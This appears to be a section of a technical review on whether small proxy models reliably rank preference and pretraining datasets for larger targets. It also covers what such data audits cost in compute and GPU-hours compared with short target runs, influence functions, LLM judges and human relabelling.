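At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that worked best for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other, so comparing the datasets at either setting would have shown one at its best and the other at its worst. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same setting was best for both, so a developer who tested only the smallest model would have had no warning of this problem.

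Some of this may come from the datasets' sizes rather than their contents. Each run went through its dataset once, which took about 2,031 updates for Dolci and 469 for UltraFeedback. A model that gets fewer updates may need larger updates to learn as much. Even then, a common setting would be no fairer, because developers often have to choose between datasets of different sizes.

Mahadik and colleagues compared settings within each dataset, not the datasets themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that a wrong setting changed which dataset came out ahead. They also tested only two datasets, trained once with each combination, and found many of the best settings at the edge of the range they tried. The clearest evidence of a changed ranking comes from pretraining.

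### Evidence from pretraining

Pretraining is a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It uses no preference labels, and researchers usually judge the model by how well it predicts new text or answers benchmark questions.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, pretrained models of several sizes on ten collections of text. Six collections came from a single source each, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. They measured how closely the losses of small models tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model across the ten collections. Smaller models also trained on proportionally less text, so a 57-million-parameter model, about 13 times smaller than the large one, used 175 times less compute.

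The losses of these proxies generally tracked those of the large model closely on six test sets. Proxies with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, still did well on four of the sets but were less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both contain questions with factual answers.

Khaddaj and colleagues also found that some small models were no more accurate than random guessing on two multiple-choice tests, yet their losses still tracked the large model's. A proxy can therefore be informative even when it seems to have learned nothing. A slightly higher probability for the right answer lowers the loss well before the increase is large enough to change the model's answer.

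Selecting training text is a more demanding use of proxies than comparing whole collections, and the results were weaker. Every proxy the researchers used to select text for the 760-million-parameter model did better than random selection, but the benefit started to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. For comparing whole collections, 1/175 of the compute was enough.

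Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, studied reasoning, where accuracy is an especially poor measure for small models. With more training, the accuracy of larger models on a set of competition mathematics problems rose steadily, while a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall. They instead measured how well the small model predicted each word of a correct solution written by a much stronger model. They gave more weight to the words the stronger model was most confident about, on the theory that these matter most to the solution.

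With this score, Koh and colleagues' proxies of fewer than 100 million parameters put 80.8% of pairs of datasets in the right order for a 1.2-billion-parameter target. The comparison covered 25 pretraining datasets, which form 300 pairs, so the proxies got roughly 58 pairs wrong. The older measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to be as reliable. The proxies that used the least compute had 3.7 million parameters, and with some of the older measures they did no better than chance.

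### Why a very small learning rate helps

Koh and colleagues took their method of ranking datasets from an existing benchmark suite, DataDecide. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that this suite trains its models with the same settings on every dataset. In practice, the team that trains a large model tunes the settings to the data it receives. The best dataset D* is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning:

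D* = argmin over D of [ min over λ of ℓ_val(θ(D; λ)) ]

Here θ(D; λ) is the model trained on dataset D with settings λ, and ℓ_val is its loss on a common validation set.

They first showed how easily the choice of a fixed setting can change the result. They pretrained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one learning rate, DCLM led to a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with less repeated text did better on both. Practitioners might plausibly choose either rate.

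To see why, consider a single training update. Write η for the learning rate, g for the gradient of the training loss and g_val for the gradient of the validation loss. The update changes the validation loss by about

Δℓ_val ≈ −η g_val · g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures alignment, or how far an update that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. The second term measures the harm from overshooting, which depends on how sharply the validation loss curves (H). Because the second term contains η², it matters little at a very low learning rate and grows quickly as the rate rises.

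For example, suppose the alignment is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 30 for A and 10 for B. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0085 with A and 0.0075 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.03, it falls by 0.0165 with A and 0.0195 with B, so B looks better. The order changes at η = 0.02. A ranks first at any lower rate, so a developer who uses a very low rate at least gets a stable ranking.

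A ranking that stays the same across very low learning rates can still be wrong. If the developer in this example tunes the rate for each dataset, a single update can lower the loss by at most 0.017 with A and 0.032 with B, so B is the better dataset after all. The single-update argument therefore explains why rankings at very low rates don't depend on the exact rate, but not why they should match the rankings of tuned models.

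Wang and colleagues support that second claim in two other ways. They proved it for random-feature models, a simple kind of model that mathematicians use to study neural networks. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. They also tested the claim on language models in more than 20,000 training runs, with 23 pretraining datasets, several kinds of proxy, and targets of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset.

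The rank correlation between the proxies and the target was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy with rates below 10⁻⁴. A developer who chose from the top few datasets ranked by a standard-rate proxy could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given, while the gap was small with low-rate proxies. As a rule of thumb, Wang and colleagues recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for pretraining means about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. This makes the proxy a worse language model, but that doesn't matter if it is only used to rank the data.

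### A check with instruction data

Instruction data pairs each prompt with one good response, so it is closer to preference data than pretraining text is. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for the best way to filter a pool of 90,000 examples. They judged each selection by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on it and testing the result on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on some of the same selections, both good and bad. The rank correlation between the two model sizes was 0.82. They describe this as a single check and treat the small model's ranking as an approximate signal.

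Their main results suggest that such a ranking is least reliable among methods with similar scores. They tested ten methods of selecting data, including no selection, on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Average scores at the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.81, about the same as in the check at 7 billion. But much of this agreement comes from the best method, which was the same at both sizes, and the poor ones, which stayed near the bottom. The methods in second to sixth place at 1.5 billion parameters scored within two points of one another, and their order at 3 billion was unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.2.

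This comparison is rough, because some of the methods use the model itself to choose examples, so they select different data at each size. But we expect the same pattern whenever candidates are close. When Wu and colleagues ran their search three times at 1.5 billion parameters, the final scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so a half-point gap between two datasets may be noise. Even if a proxy has a high correlation over a varied set of datasets, it may not be able to choose between the best two.

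### What carries over to preference data

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments with proxy models alone can never establish that their results hold at a larger scale. Running more small experiments gives a more precise estimate of how a change of dataset affects small models, but only larger experiments can test whether large models react the same way. Some abilities also appear only above a certain model size, so a smaller proxy can't show which dataset would help develop them.

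In the DPO results, the rankings of settings by all eleven benchmarks had a correlation of 0.93 between the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 billion, the order was closer to the reverse. A developer with only the two smaller models could easily have concluded, wrongly, that rankings were stable as models grew.

König and colleagues don't dismiss proxies. They cite a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. But those researchers were predicting how performance grows with scale, and several studies have found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, which it doesn't when comparing datasets.

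For preference data, the best-supported lesson from pretraining is to choose training settings separately for each dataset. Mahadik and colleagues found that two preference datasets worked best with very different settings, and trying several settings takes little compute when the model is small. If the top-ranked dataset changes with the settings, the developer should compare the best result for each dataset and not trust a small lead. The settings chosen for the small model shouldn't be reused for the target model.

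Using a finer measure than accuracy also makes sense for reward models. Usable information, measured in bits, reflects small changes in probability that reward accuracy misses. But the developer has to test all the models on the same pairs, because an artifact can raise a model's score on held-out pairs from its own dataset. For DPO, a lower loss is weak evidence of better answers even on the same pairs, because validation loss tracked quality poorly in the Qwen3 models.

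Very low learning rates are a more doubtful import. Wang and colleagues tested them only on pretraining that goes through the data once. DPO already uses rates close to 10⁻⁶, and a rate 100 times lower over a few hundred updates might hardly change the model. We can also work out what such a run would measure. When DPO starts, every implicit reward is zero, and one small update changes the loss on a set of test pairs by about

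Δℓ_test ≈ −η (β²/4) d_train · d_test

Here d is the average gradient of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) over a set of pairs. It is the direction that makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. The method is attractive because the learning rate and β multiply the result by the same amount for every dataset, so they can't change the ranking.

The remaining factor is how closely the direction of the training pairs matches that of the test pairs. If annotators favoured long answers in both, this bias would raise the dataset's score. Pretraining has less of this problem, because the validation text is itself an example of what the model should learn to predict. With preference data, the method's accuracy would depend on the quality of the test labels, so it would need a carefully checked set of test pairs in which length and formatting don't predict which answer is preferred.

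The largest targets in these pretraining comparisons also had only about 1 billion parameters, fewer than many of the proxies that a developer might use for preference data. The direct evidence on preference datasets goes up to 72 billion parameters, but it covers only three or four datasets at a time, and the best one sometimes changed. A small proxy is therefore most useful for ruling out clearly inferior datasets. When two candidates are close, briefly training the target on each is a better test than adding more small runs.

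## What does a small-model audit cost compared with full training?

An audit with a small model can take anywhere from about 3% to several times the compute needed to train the target model. The amount depends on the small model's size, how many copies the developer trains, and how many passes they make over the data.

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a training run as

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about 2N operations per token to compute the model's predictions and another 4N to compute how to change its parameters. Scoring a pair requires only the predictions, so it takes about a third as many operations as training on it.

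### Counting in passes

A convenient unit is the pass, which here means training the target once on the whole dataset. (DPO also runs the frozen reference model on every response. A developer can store those results and reuse them, so the counts below leave them out.)

In Gao and colleagues' validation-loss method, training the six scoring models takes three passes. Three of them then score each pair, which takes about as much compute as one more pass. The final run uses only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, so the total is 4.5 passes instead of 1. If the scoring models have 3 billion parameters and the target has 7 billion, training them takes as much compute as 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3, passes of the target, and scoring takes about 0.4.

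T5-base has 220 million parameters, so it needs about 3% as much compute as a 7-billion-parameter target to train on the same text. Zhang and colleagues' ten tests require six trained copies of the model. The copies trained on only an empty string or a length difference need almost no compute, while the one trained on the text together with its altered version needs twice as much as a copy trained on the text alone. Training all six takes about as much compute as five training runs on the full text, and each further feature adds the equivalent of about four more runs.

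| Audit | Extra compute, in passes of the target |
|---|---|
| T5-base, one copy trained on the full text | 0.03 |
| T5-base, ten tests on one feature | 0.16 |
| T5-base, ten tests on ten features | 1.3 |
| The same, repeated with three random seeds | 3.9 |
| Six 3B models for a 7B target, including scoring | 1.7 |
| Six 7B models for a 7B target, including scoring | 4.0 |

These figures assume one epoch of training per model. Training for three epochs would triple the figures in the T5-base rows. A developer can save most of this compute by running only the applicability test first. For length, the test's input is a single number, so it takes almost no compute.

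Deng and colleagues' proxy scores individual pairs with little compute. For an 8-billion-parameter target, training the 3-billion-parameter proxy on 2,000 pairs and scoring all of UltraFeedback takes about 14% of the compute of one ordinary training run, nearly all of it for scoring. Deng and colleagues then trained the target on a tenth of the data, so the audit and the final run together took about a quarter of the compute of an ordinary run.

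### What the audits cost in GPU-hours

The number of arithmetic operations is only a rough guide to time and money. Song and colleagues timed their neighbour-comparison audit on HH-RLHF. Scoring all 160,800 training pairs took 9.69 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, or about two and a half hours on four of them. A language model then judged the 8,500 flagged pairs in another 14 minutes.

They compare this with the projected requirements of two older methods. TracIn compares the gradients of individual examples at several points in training. With three such points, it would take 100.5 GPU-hours, and the gradients from each point would fill 27.8 terabytes. The other method estimates the value of each pair by retraining the model on different subsets of the data. Retraining 100 times would take 2,600 GPU-hours, and a reliable estimate would need more retrainings.

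The audit used more than a third as many GPU-hours as a single training run, which would take about 26 based on the projection for 100 retrainings. The scorer was the 9-billion-parameter target model, and a smaller one should need less compute. Reading fewer neighbours would also reduce compute. On the test set, using 5 neighbours instead of 15 cut the readings per pair from 16 to 6, and the audit still confirmed 177 errors, compared with 191.

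An audit that only scores pairs can take much less GPU time than the rule of thumb suggests. In these measurements, reading every pair once took 0.65 GPU-hours, about a fortieth of a training run, compared with the third expected under the rule. Part of the difference arises because DPO reads each conversation twice, once with each response, and also runs the reference model. The rest is probably because software for running models often uses the hardware more efficiently than software for training them.

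Audits that train small models can take more compute than the rule suggests. The DPO experiments of Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, with 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation. Dividing the hours for their main dataset by the number of settings they tried at each size gives a rough estimate of GPU-hours per run.

| Model size | Parameters, relative to 14B | Training, GPU-hours | Evaluation, GPU-hours | Total, relative to 14B |
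|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4% | 23 | 41 | 32% |
| 1.7B | 12% | 32 | 36 | 33% |
| 4B | 29% | 99 | 40 | 69% |
| 8B | 57% | 105 | 33 | 69% |
| 14B | 100% | 165 | 36 | 100% |

The smallest model has 23 times fewer parameters than the largest, but training it still took about a seventh as long. Each chip processed one pair at a time, which probably left much of its capacity idle when the model was small, so larger batches would help. Evaluation was no cheaper for smaller models, because every model answered the same questions and the same large judges graded the answers. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, evaluation cost more than training. These evaluations also covered checkpoints saved during training, so a developer who tested only the final model would spend less.

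A small reward model avoids most of this expense because a developer can test it by scoring held-out pairs. It is therefore a much cheaper proxy than a DPO-trained model of the same size.

Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing their method on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 H100 GPU-hours, but they don't specify whether this includes the six scoring models. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, one pass through UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 19 GPU-hours, so half a pass would take between 9 and 10. The 8-hour estimate therefore probably covers only the final run on the selected half, though the two training setups differ.

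### Testing the data on the target itself

A small-model audit also has to be worth choosing over methods that don't use a small proxy. The costs in this table are for a target model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Short run of the target | 0.3 passes, which may count towards the final run | Whether the data improve this model |
| Influence functions on the target | More than 1 pass | Pairs that harm results on a chosen set of examples |
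| Existing 8B reward model | About 0.3 passes | Pairs whose order that model disputes |
| Large language model as judge | One call per pair | Labels that look wrong, with a reason |
| People relabelling a sample | Staff time | How often the labels are wrong, and why |

The strongest alternative to a small-model audit is a short run of the large model itself. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their combinations of learning rate and β after 600 updates, about 30% of training, and again at the end. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the combination that led after 600 updates was also the best at the end, so the early ranking was a far better guide than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They recommend using the first 20% to 30% of training to narrow down the candidates, but not to make the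 final choice.

These rankings compare settings, so they are only indirect evidence that a short run can rank datasets. The early and final scores also come from the same run, so luck in the data order affects both and makes them agree more. Still, a short run uses the large model itself, so its findings don't have to carry over from a smaller one.

Training the large model partway on each dataset can also take little extra compute. By the hours above, 30% of a run at 14 billion parameters takes about 50 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for a complete run at 1.7 billion. If the developer continues the run on the best dataset, only the hours spent on the others are extra. But a small model is often enough when one dataset is clearly better. When Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on five datasets, TuluDPO gave the best average score for the 1-billion-parameter model and all seven larger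 ones.

A partial training run can also find bad pairs. The DPO losses that outperformed the neighbour comparison on HH-RLHF were taken halfway through training and needed about as much compute as that comparison, at 8.4 to 12.4 GPU-hours. If the target model needs training anyway, much of that compute isn't extra. But if the audit finds serious errors, the developer has to start again and loses half a run. Early results can also exaggerate length bias, as they did in *WorldPM*.

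*Data-DPO* applies this approach with the shortest possible run, a single update. It records the target's loss on a small batch, updates the model once on that batch, records the loss again, and then discards the update. The examples with the largest relative drop in loss count as the most useful. A small network learns to predict these results from the text and scores the rest of the dataset. Each tested example needs two loss measurements and one training step, so by the rule of thumb, testing 5% of the data once takes about 8% of the compute of a training pass over the full dataset.

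On Vision-Flan, a set of instructions about images, training on the selected 5% gave 100.8% of the full dataset's average performance, compared with about 93% for a random 5%. But the selection also used separate scores for quality and variety, so the one-update test explains only part of this result. It is also unclear whether this would work for preference pairs, because a wrong label can be easy to learn, and a large drop in loss would then make it look useful.

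### Influence functions cost more and have shown little

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test example would change if a particular training example were removed, without retraining the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied one to a reward model with 1 billion parameters. The formula is

I(z_i, z_j) = −∇L(z_j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

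Here z_i is a training pair and z_j is a validation pair. ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive value means learning from the training pair increases the loss on the validation pair.

H⁻¹ is the hardest part to compute, because H would have a billion rows and columns for a model with a billion parameters. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias therefore considered only the 0.12% of weights that they trained and approximated the result step by step for each of 100 validation pairs. Even then, they had to limit the data to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements, and leave out the posts that the summaries described.

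Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by at most 1.5% compared with training on everything. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this gain isn't statistically significant, and with only 1,000 test pairs, it could easily be due to chance. They also tested a method that needs less compute because it leaves out H and compares the gradients directly. It did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than the full method at finding helpful ones. Accuracy fell to chance level after they removed the 30% of pairs that this simpler method rated most helpful, compared with about 56% when the full method chose the pairs.

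Both methods use the validation pairs to define harm, so a developer would need to check those pairs carefully. Given the compute required, retraining T5-base on a suspected feature is usually a better first step.

### Asking another model, or asking people

An existing reward model needs no training on the dataset. If it is the same size as the target model, scoring every pair takes about a third of the compute of a training pass. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit varies. Adding such a model's scores to those of their proxy model made almost no difference on the original UltraFeedback but raised win rates by nearly 3 points on the version with newer responses.

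The main limitation of using an existing reward model is that its scores reflect its own preferences, including any length bias. The scores also don't show whether the target model can learn from the pairs the reward model accepts. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model trained on a mixture of preference datasets. If such a mixture includes the data under audit, the model may have learned that data's errors.

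They also tried to build a better dataset by combining pairs from five datasets, keeping those with clear prompts and a chosen response that the reward model also preferred and scored highly. The resulting 170,000 pairs did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction-following tests for both of their main models. The filter had reduced the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5%. After they added about 20,000 pairs to rebalance the tasks, the average score was about 2 points above TuluDPO's on both models, with 30% fewer pairs. Scoring pairs one at a time can't reveal that a dataset needs more of a certain kind of task.

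They also used a 70-billion-parameter language model to label the prompts by task, difficulty and quality. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size uses nearly three times as much compute to process a token as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to train on it. Judging every pair with a large model can therefore take more compute than training the target model on those pairs.

Scoring pairs first with a cheaper method can reduce the number of judge calls. In the HH-RLHF audit, finding each faulty pair took about 3.1 calls among flagged pairs, compared with 6.7 among pairs picked at random. The audit found 2,750 faulty pairs, and finding as many by random checks would have taken about 10,000 more calls. The scoring took 9.69 GPU-hours, so it saved money if 1,000 judge calls cost more than one A100 hour, which they probably do.

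The developer finds fewer faulty records per comparison further down the list. On the test set, the first 100 comparisons yielded 53 confirmed faulty records, while the last 150 yielded 48. The choice of judge also matters. Song and colleagues tried three judges, and any two of them agreed on only 60% to 68% of cases.

People are too slow to check a whole dataset, but they can check a sample. Suppose one comparison takes three minutes (an invented figure). Checking all 160,800 pairs once would take about 8,000 hours, while having three people each check the same 200 pairs would take 30 hours in total. If 30% of the labels in that sample were wrong, the standard error would be about 3 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a bad dataset from a good one. Checking 200 pairs takes the same time for a larger dataset. But the checkers need clear instructions, or they may repeat the original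 annotators' mistakes, such as approving links without opening them.

### Would a better small model make a better auditor?

T5-base is an old model, and some of its mistakes come from lack of knowledge. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained much stronger models of similar size. The TinyRM models have 150 or 400 million parameters and start from ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and was trained to fill in missing words. Each model reads the prompt and both responses, then fills in the blank in a statement of which response is better.

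The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of a reward model 175 times larger than the bigger TinyRM. The specialists are separate models, each trained on one subject, while the combined model was trained on all three together.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists, 150M | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| TinyRM specialists, 400M | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
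| TinyRM combined, 400M | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

TinyRM processes both responses at once, while RewardBench normally has the model score each one separately, so their results aren't directly comparable. This isn't a disadvantage for an audit, because T5-base also processes both responses together. Training a 400-million-parameter model takes about 6% of the compute of a training pass for a 7-billion-parameter target, and using an existing one only to score pairs takes about 2%.

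A stronger model should wrongly flag fewer correctly labelled pairs. But TinyRM is weakest at chat, which matters because open-ended questions make up a large part of most preference datasets. Pan raised the chat score to 83.9% with extra training on conversations, but this is still well below the larger model's score. The developer also has to sort the pairs by subject before using the specialists. The combined model avoids this step but is much less accurate.

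The high reasoning score may also come partly from surface features. An older DeBERTa-based reward model of about the same size scored only 38.5% on this section, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model is unlikely to be wrong that consistently unless some surface feature separates the good answers from the bad ones, and a model that learned to associate that feature with the correct answers would score very well.

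Pan tested how well TinyRM judges responses, but a model that does this well may not produce useful findings about a dataset. A better test would use T5-base and TinyRM to filter the same preference data, removing the same number of pairs with each, and then train the target model on each filtered dataset. Until someone runs that comparison, TinyRM is a promising candidate, especially for reasoning and safety data.

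### When does an audit pay for itself?

An audit saves money only if it prevents enough wasted training to cover its own cost and the cost of its false alarms. The expected gain is

G = p d L − (1 − p) f F − A

Here p is the chance that the dataset has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the audit catches it, and L is the cost of a wasted training run. f is the chance of a false alarm on a sound dataset, F is the cost of each false alarm, and A is the cost of the audit.

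All the numbers in this example are invented. Let a full run cost 100 and the audit 5. The chance of a serious flaw is 20%, the false-alarm rate is 20%, and each false alarm costs 20 in delays and unnecessary checks. Then

G = 0.2 × d × 100 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 20d − 8.2

The audit gains 3.8 if it catches 60% of serious flaws, breaks even at 41%, and loses 0.2 at 40%. An audit that costs a twentieth of the training run can therefore still lose money if it misses too many serious flaws. False alarms add 3.2 to the cost, so halving their rate would lower the break-even point to 33%.

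The chance of a flaw matters just as much. An audit that catches 60% of serious flaws is worth its cost only if at least 14% of datasets have one. Auditing a carefully checked dataset like HelpSteer2 may not be worth it, while auditing a new collection of web votes probably is.

The same calculation works for a short run of the target. Suppose the developer checks the target after 30% of training, the check costs 2, and false alarms are as common and as costly as before. If the data are sound, the run continues. If the check catches a flaw, it saves the remaining 70, so the gain is 14d − 5.2. The short run has to catch 64% of flaws to match a small-model audit that catches 60%. This seems achievable for flaws that are visible that early in training, because the short run tests the target itself.

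The small-model audit saves more when the developer plans several runs on the same data. Mahadik and colleagues trained each model with at least nine combinations of settings, and a flaw discovered after nine runs would waste 900 instead of 100. The gain from the same audit is then 180d − 8.2, which would be positive even if the audit caught only one serious flaw in twenty.
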